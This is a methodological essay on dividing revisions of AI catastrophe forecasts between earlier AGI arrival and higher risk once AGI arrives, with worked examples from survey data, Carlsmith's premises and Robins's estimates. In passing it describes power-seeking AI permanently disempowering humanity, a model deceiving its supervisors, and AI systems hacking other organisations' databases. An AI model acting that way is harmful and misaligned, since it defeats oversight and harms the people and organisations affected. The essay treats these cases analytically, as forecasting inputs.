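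| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. Their shared reason concerns conditional risk, and readers could easily conclude that rapid progress makes AGI five times as dangerous.

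But the two scenarios also differ in whether AGI has arrived. With rapid progress it exists by 2030, while with slow progress it may not exist even by 2100. If AGI is equally dangerous whenever it comes, any catastrophe follows at once, and lesser AI cannot cause one, then the 10% risk under rapid progress is the risk of catastrophe given that AGI exists. On those assumptions, arrival would explain the whole gap between the scenarios if slow progress left a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, because 20% of 10% is 2%, the risk under slow progress.

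A 20% chance seems too low given that a few weeks earlier, in LEAP's eighth wave (April and May), the experts' median probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel would have to agree that such a system existed for it to count.

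The median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Multiplying these by the 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Most of the probability therefore falls long after 2030. A slow start rules out AGI by 2030 and makes its arrival in the following years less likely, but it would also have to rule out most of the later dates to lower the total from 80% to 20%.

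But the probability of AGI after a slow start should be below 80%, because 80% is an average that includes faster futures. Nobody asked the experts for that probability, but the split of the fivefold gap depends on it.

| Chance of AGI by 2100 after a slow start | Ratio due to arrival | Ratio left for conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 4 |

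The last column is probably too high, because it ignores the time between arrival and catastrophe. Under rapid progress AGI exists by 2030, but half of the risk by 2100 comes after 2050, so the experts evidently expect the danger to last for decades. Later arrival would leave fewer of those decades before 2100. Suppose a slow start leaves a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, with arrival in 2065. If the danger then built up as it does under rapid progress, with a 5% risk over the first 20 years and another 5% over the next 50, the risk over the 35 years to 2100 would be 6.5%. Multiplying by the 60% chance of arrival gives an overall risk of 3.9%.

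In this example, later and less certain arrival cuts the risk from 10% to about 4%. The experts' answer for slow progress was 2%, about half of that, which would mean they think AGI is about half as dangerous if it comes after a slow start. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two waves of the survey, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. It does suggest that the experts' schedule slopes downwards, though much less steeply than the fivefold gap between 10% and 2% implies.

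For 2050, the timing of AGI's arrival could by itself explain the whole gap. The experts' overall probability of AGI by then was about 40%. A slow start could plausibly cut that to 20%, while rapid progress would make AGI by then nearly certain, or about five times as likely.

### Differences between people

People who expect AGI sooner also tend to give higher estimates of the danger, though this doesn't necessarily mean they think the date itself affects the danger. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks, surveyed attendees. The 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median year for an even chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in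 the 2025 economy, was 2033. The correlation between the year each respondent gave and their risk estimate was −0.25.

The answers for risk by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, and differences in the probability of AGI arriving by then can explain very little of that range. The latest answer for AGI was 2045, 55 years before 2100. Suppose the person who gave it put 90% on AGI by 2100, while someone with a much shorter timeline put 100%. If both put the conditional risk at 30%, their risks by 2100 would be 27% and 30%.

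Some respondents may believe that early AGI is more dangerous, but the correlation would also appear if each of them thought the danger was the same whenever AGI arrived. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly has a reason both to expect AGI soon and to doubt that people could control it, while someone who expects slow, difficult progress has a reason to expect it later and to worry less about control.

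The choice of respondents could affect the correlation too. Inviting one group with short timelines and high risk estimates and another with neither would produce a correlation between timelines and risk estimates, even if they were unrelated within each group. Selection can also weaken the correlation. One reader of the results pointed out that people who think AGI is far off are less likely to work on AI safety. Those who do so anyway may be unusually worried about how dangerous it would be.

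The relationship is also weak. The expected date accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates, and with 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

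## How can a change be divided between arrival and conditional risk?

Readers can divide a change in by-date risk between arrival and conditional risk if the forecaster published probabilities for both before and after the change. Suppose a forecaster raises the probability that AGI arrives by 2100 from 60% to 90%, and the probability of extinction if it does from 10% to 12%. The risk of extinction by 2100 rises from 6% to 10.8%, an increase of 4.8 percentage points.

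The simplest method is to update one belief at a time and see how much the by-date risk changes. With the new arrival probability and the old conditional risk, the by-date risk would be 90% of 10%, or 9%. That is 3.0 points higher than before, and the new conditional risk then adds the other 1.8. But we could equally well update conditional risk first, which gives 60% of 12%, or 7.2%. In that order, conditional risk adds only 1.2 points and arrival adds 3.6.

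| Belief changed first | Points from arrival | Points from conditional risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival probability | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Conditional risk | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

Both orders account for the full 4.8 points, but they differ by 0.6 points on how much came from arrival. To see why, picture a rectangle whose width is the arrival probability and whose height is the conditional risk, so that its area is the by-date risk. Widening it from 60% to 90% adds a strip at the side, and raising it from 10% to 12% adds a strip along the top. Doing both also adds a small corner piece, 30% wide and 2% high, which neither change would have added alone:

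**4.8 points = 3.0 (side strip) + 1.2 (top strip) + 0.6 (corner piece)**

The corner piece is the interaction between the two changes. When both beliefs rise, we count it toward whichever belief we change second. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) explains that both orders of change give the same division if the interaction is zero. For a product of two beliefs, the interaction is zero only when one of them has not changed.

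The order in which we correct the factors can even determine which one looks more important. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, imagine a sales model that predicts a price of $2 and a volume of 16 units, when the true values are $1 and 10, so it overestimates revenue by $22. If we correct the price first, price accounts for $16 of the error and volume for $6, but if we correct the volume first, price accounts for only $10 and volume for $12.

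### Sharing out the interaction

The midpoint split avoids the choice by averaging the two orders. In the AGI example it gives arrival 3.3 points and conditional risk 1.5, so each receives half of the interaction. A quicker way to get the same answer is to multiply the change in each belief by the average of the other's old and new values:

**points from arrival = change in arrival probability × average conditional risk = 30% × 11% = 3.3**

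**points from conditional risk = change in conditional risk × average arrival probability = 2% × 75% = 1.5**

This is the simplest case of the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Each member receives the amount they would add by joining, averaged over every order in which the group could form. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) derives the midpoint formula for a product of two factors. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) shows that a rule climate modellers have for dividing interactions among factors is also the Shapley value.

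According to Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, this is the only division that has all four of these properties. The parts add up to the whole, the order of the factors makes no difference, and a factor that has no effect gets nothing. The fourth property is that the splits of separate outcomes add up to the split of their sum. For example, if a forecaster gives separate risks for extinction and for permanent disempowerment, splitting the change in each risk and adding the results gives the same answer as adding the risks first and splitting the change in the total.

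The logarithmic split uses ratios instead of differences. In the example, arrival probability grew by a factor of 1.5 and conditional risk by a factor of 1.2, which together make 1.8, the factor by which the by-date risk grew. Logarithms turn this multiplication into an addition:

**ln 1.5 + ln 1.2 = ln 1.8, or about 0.41 + 0.18 = 0.59**

Arrival accounts for about 69% of the sum, so it gets 3.31 of the 4.8 points, and conditional risk gets the other 1.49. The midpoint method gives almost the same results, 3.3 and 1.5, but the two methods differ more when the changes are large. If arrival probability rose from 5% to 100% and conditional risk from 10% to 20%, the midpoint method would attribute 73% of the rise to arrival, and the logarithmic method 81%.

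Mei and Lin note that the logarithmic split lacks the fourth property and can't be calculated directly when a value is zero, because zero has no logarithm. They replace each zero with a tiny positive number. If a forecaster used to see no chance of AGI by 2030 and now sees some, this method would assign almost the whole rise in the forecast to arrival, however much the conditional risk had also changed. The midpoint split can use zeros directly, so it is usually the better choice for AI forecasts.

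Another option is to report the interaction as a separate item, since it belongs to neither belief alone. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, objects that a separate interaction appears only because the analyst chose one set of values as the baseline. If we use the new beliefs as the baseline in the AGI example, arrival accounts for 3.6 points, conditional risk for 1.8, and the interaction for minus 0.6. We have no obvious reason to prefer the old beliefs as the baseline.

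Averaging the two orders can hide a disagreement between them, though. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion, and that an average does not show when this has happened. If arrival probability doubled from 30% to 60% and conditional risk doubled from 10% to 20%, each would account for 3 of the 9 points if changed first and 6 if changed second. The average is 4.5 for each, so both results are worth reporting beside it. In the main example, arrival accounts for between 3.0 and 3.6 of the 4.8 points, which is more than half in either order.

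The two beliefs can also move in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of a forecaster whose by-date risk rose from 6% to 9% even though their conditional risk fell. The midpoint split attributes 5.25 points to arrival and −2.25 points to conditional risk. These are 175% and −75% of the three-point rise, percentages that are hard to interpret. Das Gupta recommends ignoring negative percentages and reading the points instead.

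### Kitagawa's method and the risk schedule

The midpoint split comes from demography. A town full of pensioners can have a higher death rate than a town full of students even if people of the same age are equally likely to die in both. Demographers therefore want to know how much of a difference in death rates comes from the make-up of the two populations and how much from the death rates at each age. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a general method for dividing such differences. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out the formula, which multiplies the difference in make-up by the average of the two sets of rates, and the difference in rates by the average make-up. Kitagawa also offered a version that reports the interaction separately.

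The method also works for one population at two dates. The US death rate fell from 9.4 per 1,000 people in 1970 to 8.7 in 1985. Das Gupta calculates that lower death rates among people of the same age and race reduced it by 2.2, but the ageing of the population raised it by 1.5, so the change in the overall rate hides most of the improvement.

Bergeron-Boucher, Oeppen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* that Kitagawa's method also applies to probabilities. They use it to compare breast cancer survival in different regions of Denmark, dividing patients by age and by how advanced the cancer was at diagnosis. We can divide a forecast by arrival period in the same way. The probability of arrival in each period replaces the share of people in each age group, and the conditional risk for that period replaces that group's death rate.

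Suppose the forecaster in the main example had published a risk schedule with two periods, and that any catastrophe would follow soon after arrival:

| AGI arrives | Probability, old → new | Conditional risk, old → new | Points from new probabilities | Points from new conditional risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2050 | 20% → 60% | 12% → 13% | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 2050–2100 | 40% → 30% | 9% → 10% | −0.95 | 0.35 |
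| **By 2100** | **60% → 90%** | **10% → 12% (average)** | **4.05** | **0.75** |

For AGI before 2050, the probability rises by 40 points and the average of the old and new conditional risks is 12.5%. Multiplying these gives 5.0 points. The other entries are calculated the same way. The overall figures are the same as before, but conditional risk now accounts for 0.75 points of the rise instead of 1.5. The forecaster raised the risk for each period by one point, but the average risk across periods rose by two because more of the probability now falls in the more dangerous early period.

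We can therefore divide the 4.8 points into three parts. The higher probability that AGI arrives by 2100 contributes 3.3 points, the shift towards earlier and more dangerous dates contributes 0.75, and the increase in danger at any given date contributes another 0.75. With only the overall arrival probability and the average conditional risk, we would have attributed both of the last two parts to greater danger.

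Wide periods can cause the same error on a smaller scale. If a forecaster moves probability from the 2040s to the 2030s, the probability in the row for AGI before 2050 doesn't change. But if the forecaster thinks AGI would be more dangerous in the 2030s than in the 2040s, the average conditional risk for that row will rise, and the split will count a change in timing as a change in danger. Narrower periods reduce this problem.

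A change in the expected delay between arrival and catastrophe would be a further factor. With three factors there are six possible orders, and the Shapley value averages over all of them. Suppose the forecaster in the main example had originally thought there was an 80% chance that a catastrophe following AGI's arrival by 2100 would itself come by then, and now considers that certain. The by-date risk would rise by 6 points, from 4.8% to 10.8%, with about 3.0 points coming from arrival, 1.4 from conditional risk and 1.7 from the shorter delay. (The parts add up to slightly more than 6 because of rounding.)

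### The ceiling test

Many forecasters announce a new by-date risk without giving their new estimates of arrival or conditional risk. The change then can't be fully divided between the two, but their old estimates may show that the rise is too large to come from earlier arrival alone.

An arrival probability cannot exceed 100%. If the conditional risk is the same for every arrival date and has not changed, the by-date risk can therefore rise no higher than the conditional risk itself. We can find that from the old figures:

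**ceiling = old by-date risk ÷ old arrival probability**

In the main example, the ceiling is 6% divided by 60%, or 10%. The new figure is 10.8%, so even certainty about arrival could not account for the whole rise, and the average conditional risk must have increased to at least 10.8%.

That increase could still come from the timeline if the forecaster thinks early AGI is more dangerous. The ceiling then rises to the highest conditional risk in the old schedule. By-date risk cannot exceed this ceiling because the arrival probabilities that weight the conditional risks add up to at most 100%.

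The new figure of 10.8% is below the highest conditional risk in the old schedule, which was 12% for AGI before 2050, so a new timeline alone could have produced the whole rise. For example, the old conditional risks of 12% and 9% give exactly 10.8% if there is a 60% chance of AGI before 2050 and a 40% chance of AGI later in the century. A reader who had only the old schedule and the new by-date risk could not tell that the forecaster had raised both conditional risks. Conditional risk must have risen if the new figure is above the old schedule's highest conditional risk, but it may also have risen if the figure is lower.

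The test is most useful for distant dates, because a forecaster who was already nearly sure of AGI by then starts close to the ceiling. If they gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, earlier arrival alone could raise their estimate of the risk by that year up to fivefold. The test works only for rises, because a lower arrival probability could explain any fall in by-date risk, even to zero.

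Both ceilings hold only if the definitions of AGI and catastrophe have stayed the same. The 10% ceiling also requires that earlier arrival does not leave more time for a catastrophe before 2100. The 12% ceiling does not require this if the schedule counts catastrophes at any time after arrival. Catastrophes caused by AI short of AGI are a smaller problem, because including them in the old by-date risk makes the calculated 10% ceiling too high. A new figure above that ceiling therefore still indicates higher conditional risk, as long as AGI is more dangerous than lesser AI.

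Rounding can matter more. If "6%" could mean anything from 5.5% to 6.5%, and "60%" anything from 55% to 65%, the 10% ceiling could be as low as 8.5% or as high as 11.8%. A higher arrival probability alone could then explain a new figure of 10.8%, but not one of 20%.

### The horizon comparison

Another test is possible when a forecaster has given risks for at least two dates, both before and after a revision. If the forecaster raises every conditional risk by a fifth and changes nothing else, each term in the by-date sum grows by a fifth, and so does the total, whichever year the sum stops at.

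An earlier timeline usually has a larger effect on near dates, as the worked example with Lifland's schedule showed. When conditional risk is the same for every arrival date, it cancels out of the comparison, and the by-date risk grows by the same factor as the arrival probability. In the two-period example, the probability of AGI by 2050 tripled from 20% to 60%, while the probability by 2100 grew by half, from 60% to 90%. The schedule in the example is not quite flat, which changes the factors slightly:

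| Beliefs | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4% | 6% |
| Every conditional risk raised by a fifth | 2.9% (1.2 times) | 7.2% (1.2 times) |
| New timeline only | 7.2% (3 times) | 9.9% (1.65 times) |
| New timeline and new conditional risks | 7.8% (3.25 times) | 10.8% (1.8 times) |

The first and last rows alone are enough to rule out a uniform increase in conditional risk as the whole explanation, because the risk by 2050 grew by a much larger factor than the risk by 2100. The comparison should use factors rather than percentage points. Raising every conditional risk by a fifth adds about half a point to the risk by 2050 and 1.2 points to the risk by 2100, which might wrongly suggest that the forecaster had become more worried about the later years.

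Near-date risks can rise by a larger factor than later ones even if the forecaster's AGI timeline has not changed. This will happen if the forecaster decides that only early AGI is more dangerous than they had thought, or expects catastrophe to follow arrival more quickly. The comparison works best if the forecaster has given some reason to think that these beliefs stayed the same.

Changes in timelines do not always produce the expected pattern either. Suppose a forecaster put 20% on AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2100, mainly because they doubted that AGI was possible at all. If those doubts faded and the figures rose to 30% and 90%, the estimated risk of catastrophe by each date would grow by half, just as it would if every conditional risk had grown by half. A forecaster who moved probability from the 2090s to the 2060s would raise the estimated risk by 2070 but not by 2050. The test therefore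 assumes that the revision moves much of the timeline earlier, including the part before the nearer date.

Proportional changes need careful interpretation when risks are very small or very large. A near-date risk that appears to double from 1% to 2% may have risen only from 1.4% to 1.6% before rounding. A forecaster who already puts conditional risk at 90% cannot raise it by a fifth, so even if their estimates of danger rose generally, they could not all rise by that proportion.

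### Limits of attribution

A split measures how far each belief moved, but one piece of evidence, such as an impressive new model that deceives its supervisors, may have moved both. If such evidence changed the forecaster's mind in the main example, the larger share for arrival does not mean that news about timing outweighed separate news about danger. Kitagawa, as Das Gupta notes, similarly pointed out that a population's make-up and its rates seldom change independently.

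Sometimes the beliefs are so closely connected that replacing one at a time makes no sense. A forecaster might once have expected AGI late in the century from some unknown design, and now expect it soon from language models. Their old estimate of conditional risk assumed the unknown design, so combining it with the new timeline would describe a view they have never held. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the same difficulty in forecasts of bank losses, where a new model may not run on the old data. They recommend treating such inputs as a single factor. For an AI forecast, this would mean reporting the whole change together with the forecaster's explanation.

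A split also doesn't identify what happened in the world to change the forecast. Das Gupta warns that the effects "do not necessarily imply any causal relationships". *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which applies Kitagawa's method to deaths among women and men, calls the result arithmetic that does not by itself identify a mechanism. If two AI companies began to race and cut back their safety work, a forecaster might expect AGI sooner and think it more dangerous. The split could assign most of the extra risk to earlier arrival, even though ending the race and restoring the safety work might remove all of it.

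Forecasts from groups raise a different problem, because platforms and expert panels usually publish medians. One person's arrival probability and conditional risk multiply to give their by-date risk, but the medians of a group need not. Keiding and Clayton discuss a related trap in comparisons of death rates, where a ratio of averages differs from an average of ratios. Here are three invented forecasters, of whom only the third changes any belief:

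| Forecaster | Arrival by 2100 | Conditional risk | By-date risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 20% → 60% | 20% | 4% → 12% |
| **Median** | **50% → 60%** | **20%** | **4% → 12%** |

The median by-date risk triples, although the median arrival probability rises by only a fifth. Dividing the first median by the second makes conditional risk appear to rise from 8% to 20%, even though nobody changed their estimate of it. Splitting each person's change separately and then averaging the results avoids this error, but requires the individual answers. Here, by-date risk rises by an average of 2.7 points, all of it from arrival.

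A forecast can also change without any new belief about AI. A question may switch from extinction to a broader definition of catastrophe, a panel may lose its most sceptical members, or a platform may start combining forecasts in a new way. These changes need a separate category, just as Mei and Lin treat a new model or a manual adjustment as a separate input. Otherwise their effects will be counted as changes in arrival or conditional risk.

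To measure how much of a change comes from a new definition, panel or method, we need a figure that connects the old forecast to the new one. Suppose a forecaster gave a 6% risk of extinction by 2100 and later gives a 10.8% risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment by the same date. If they would originally have put the broader risk at 9%, then 3 of the 4.8 percentage points come from the broader definition, and 1.8 remain to be divided between arrival and conditional risk. If a panel's membership has changed, we can limit the comparison to people who answered both times, and if a platform has changed its method, we can apply the new method to the old forecasts. Without a connecting figure, we cannot tell how much of the change reflects new beliefs about AI.

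## What changed when individual forecasters revised their figures?

Hardly anyone has published all the figures needed to work out how much of a revision came from expecting AI earlier and how much from expecting greater danger once it arrives. Joe Carlsmith and Liam Robins, a mathematics student who blogs about AI, came closest, and both explained why they changed their minds. Carlsmith roughly doubled his risk estimate in about a year, and Robins raised his fivefold in a little over a year, but earlier arrival accounts for little or none of either increase.

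### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems that people have lost control of permanently disempower almost all of humanity, drastically reducing the value of the futures still open to us. These systems, which he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware), outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

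Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
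| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to over 10%, but he didn't give new probabilities for the premises.

Under the ceiling test, earlier arrival alone cannot account for his new figure. If APS systems were certain to become possible by 2070 and the other five probabilities stayed the same, the total would be 7.9%. Arrival could also include the incentives to build the systems, since a system has not arrived just because people could build it. Making both of the first two premises certain gives 9.9%, which is still below the new figure.

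However, the margin is small. Carlsmith said in 2021 that he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Adding two points raises his starting estimate from 5.1% to 7.1% and the ceiling from 7.9% to 11%, so certainty about arrival could have raised his estimate past 10%. The test also doesn't account for delay, so a much earlier timeline could raise the risk by 2070 a little further.

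Carlsmith's own explanation is better evidence of why he revised his figure than the arithmetic is. In 2023 he recalled that he changed his mind because his 5% implied such a low conditional risk. He imagined facing a machine that was far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, or billions of such machines, and expected to be much more than 8% scared. The 65% matters to this explanation only because he divided the 5% by it to get the 8%. He had already written in 2021 that assuming the systems exist would raise his figure, but he had apparently not asked himself whether he believed the result.

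If he kept the 65%, a total above 10% implies a conditional risk above 15.4%, about twice the old one. Small changes to several premises are almost enough to produce that increase. Raising the third and fifth from 40% to 50%, and the fourth from 65% to 80%, brings the total to 9.9%.

Setting his explanation aside, we can estimate how much arrival could have contributed by assuming that he became certain of it and ended at exactly 10%. The midpoint split would then attribute 3.1 of the 4.9 points to arrival and 1.7 to conditional risk. By his own account, all 4.9 points came from conditional risk.

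Expecting to be more afraid later is not obviously evidence of greater danger. A person with a flying phobia knows that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to raise their estimate today. Carlsmith accepts the example but generally trusts his future self about AI, because his future self will have seen how things turned out. He would also defer to his future self if he expected to find AI less frightening once he encountered it.

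In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland complains that Carlsmith's report treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state where catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. He thinks this framing may push Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards low estimates. Carlsmith had checked for a related problem, that a long chain of premises can produce a low probability just by being long. He compressed the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six.

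### The limit on predictable rises

The doubling bothered Carlsmith for another reason. The rule that possible later forecasts should average out to the present one also limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose someone's probability is now p, and there is a chance q that evidence will multiply it by x. Even if it falls to zero in every other case, the average of their future estimates is q × x × p. That average cannot exceed p, so:

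**chance of an x-fold rise ≤ 1/x**

Forecasters should see at most a 50% chance that their probability will double, and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. The traveller on the river had an 80% chance of seeing the probability rise from 8% to 10%, which is exactly the limit for an increase by a factor of 1.25.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of causing catastrophe whenever it arrives, and puts 65% on it arriving by the fixed date. If they learn that it has arrived, their figure for catastrophe by that date will be multiplied by 1/0.65, or 1.54. Someone who is fairly sure AGI is coming can therefore predict that their figure will rise, but the surer they are, the smaller the rise they can predict. On Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, the predictable rise was from 5.1% to 7.9%. His 5.1% should have equalled the probability-weighted average of his possible later figures,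 so he should have given at most a 51% chance to reaching 10%.

The limit is much tighter for people who think catastrophe very unlikely. Carlsmith gives the example of the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the probability at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think they have at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. If a new model impresses them so much that they feel "at least 1%" worried, they should have thought beforehand that the chance of being so impressed was at most one in 50,000. If they had expected a model that good, trying it doesn't justify the increase.

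Carlsmith asked whether he had seen enough worrying evidence since 2021 to justify more than doubling his estimate. He answered that maybe he had, or maybe he had just been wrong, in which case it was best to say "oops". He did not conclude that forecasters should stick to old numbers. The limit applies to changes that come from evidence, not to correcting mistakes.

It also assumes a steadier estimate than most people have. Carlsmith wrote in a footnote to his report that his central figure moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the resulting estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%. A reader who compared his estimate on a gloomy day in 2021 with his estimate on a typical day in 2022 might have seen no rise. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can keep only some of the evidence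 in mind at once, so the number they give depends on which part they are thinking about.

### Robins's tree of claims

Robins published far more of his working. He estimated the chance that each of 11 claims is true. The claims, drawn up by Liron Shapira, host of the show *Doom Debates*, are possible reasons to think AI won't doom us. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) compares his new figure with the 3.38% he gave just over a year before.

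Before the 3.38%, he had published a lower figure in the version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 June 2025, titled *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. There he gave a 50% probability that AI won't try to conquer the universe, but the 2026 post lists both his old and new probabilities for this as 25%. Changing that one number in his calculation turns 2.76% into 3.38%, so this early revision came from a change in conditional risk, not in when he expected AI to arrive.

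The 3.38% and 17.42% figures come from these probabilities. Robins merged two of the claims into one about whether people could stop a misaligned AGI, and gave no number for the last claim, that worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning.

| Claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
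| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| If a misaligned AGI emerges, people will identify and stop it | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
| People can solve the alignment of superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
| Once they have solved it, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |

He used "AGI" to mean AI that can outperform people at all significant cognitive tasks. His totals can be reconstructed as a tree. Multiplying the probabilities in a single chain would not give them, because doom can come about in two ways.

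In Robins's 2025 estimate, AGI is hostile only if intelligence has not made it good, it tries to conquer the universe, and nobody has solved alignment. If AGI arrives, the chance of all three was 70% × 75% × 80%, or 42%. Hostile AI leads to doom unless people stop it or it spares us, so this branch contributes 42% × 80% × 99%, or about 33%. In the other 58% of cases, Robins still expected things to go badly a fifth of the time, which adds nearly 12%. The two branches total about 45%, and the small chances that AI can't go far beyond us or can't threaten us physically lower his conditional risk to 44.2%. Multiplying that by the 85% chance of AGI by 2040 gives 37.5%.

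The same tree with the 2026 probabilities gives a conditional risk of 44.4% and a total of 42.2%. Both totals match those Robins published. He calls them his "inside view", meaning what his own reasoning implies before he considers other people's opinions.

Three of the claims changed between the two posts. Here is the effect of making each change by itself in the 2025 tree:

| Change | New inside view | Difference |
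|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2040 rises from 85% to 95% | 42.0% | +4.4 points |
| Chance that intelligence yields goodness falls from 30% to 15% | 42.0% | +4.4 points |
| Chance that people stop a misaligned AGI rises from 20% to 30% | 34.1% | −3.5 points |
| All three together | 42.2% | +4.7 points |

He expected AGI sooner because AI agents had improved greatly and AI had made breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. He became less hopeful that intelligence brings goodness, partly because his philosophical views had shifted and partly because increasingly capable systems had done things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases. He called the evidence from these systems fairly weak. But he became more hopeful that people could stop a misaligned AGI, because several AI incidents had alarmed companies and officials without causing a catastrophe.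 This suggested that the dangers would emerge gradually enough for people to respond.

The midpoint split attributes 4.4 of the 4.7 points to earlier arrival and only 0.2 to higher conditional risk, with the remainder due to rounding. So Robins's inside view rose almost entirely because he expected AGI sooner. His view of the danger also changed, but in two ways that happened to nearly cancel in the overall conditional risk. The claim about goodness raised it by nearly five points, and the claim about stopping AI lowered it by about four and a half.

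### Robins's discount

None of this explains how Robins got to 17.42%. In 2025 he thought 37.5% was far too high. He multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) thought AI was unlikely to kill everyone, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. Together these factors come to 0.09, which reduces 37.5% to 3.38%.

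The discount was so large that the tree had little effect on his forecast. Even if his own reasoning had made doom certain, the discount would have reduced the figure to 9%. He could not have reached 17.42% by changing his beliefs about AGI's arrival or its danger without also changing the discount.

Robins called the three multipliers Bayes factors, which measure how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over another. But a Bayes factor should multiply the *odds*, and he multiplied the probability. His inside view of 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.6 to 1. Multiplying those by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054 to 1, or a probability of 5.1%. So 3.38% was too low even if he was right about how strong the three pieces of evidence were.

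In 2026 he dropped the first and third reasons. He now argued that past prophets of doom were mostly cranks, while the people warning about AI include leading experts in the field. He also thought humanity's survival so far meant nothing, since nobody would be here to notice if it had died out. Developers, he thought, might press ahead despite believing in the danger. Many had also spoken up, with over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signing a statement in July 2026 that asked the US government to help pace progress.

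He kept the superforecasters but changed how he used them. He now took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their median forecast of 0.88% and 40% on his own inside view:

**0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%**

Combining each tree with each method shows which change mattered more:

| | 2025 tree | 2026 tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 discount | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 2026 weighted average | 15.5% | 17.4% |

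Robins's new method alone would have raised his figure by more than 12 points, while his new beliefs about AI would have raised it by less than half a point if he had kept his old discount. If each change's effect is averaged over every order in which the changes could be made, the method accounts for 12.9 of the 14 points, his beliefs about when AI will arrive for 1.1, and conditional risk for less than 0.1. Robins also attributes most of the increase to changing his model.

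Two changes of method each roughly doubled the figure. Dropping the first and third reasons but keeping the old factor of 0.2 would have raised it from 3.8% to 8.4%. The rest of the increase came from giving the superforecasters less weight. Robins admits that the 60% weight he now gives them is largely arbitrary. At 80%, the weight he says he gave them in 2025, the new calculation would give 9.1%.

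The average also combines forecasts of different events. The superforecasters' 0.88% is for a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity, while Robins's tree concerns doom from AGI that arrives by 2040. The mismatch has little effect on the average because the superforecasters' figure is so small. Using their 2.4% for 2100 instead would give an average of 18.3%, and using their 0.1% for 2030 would give 16.9%.

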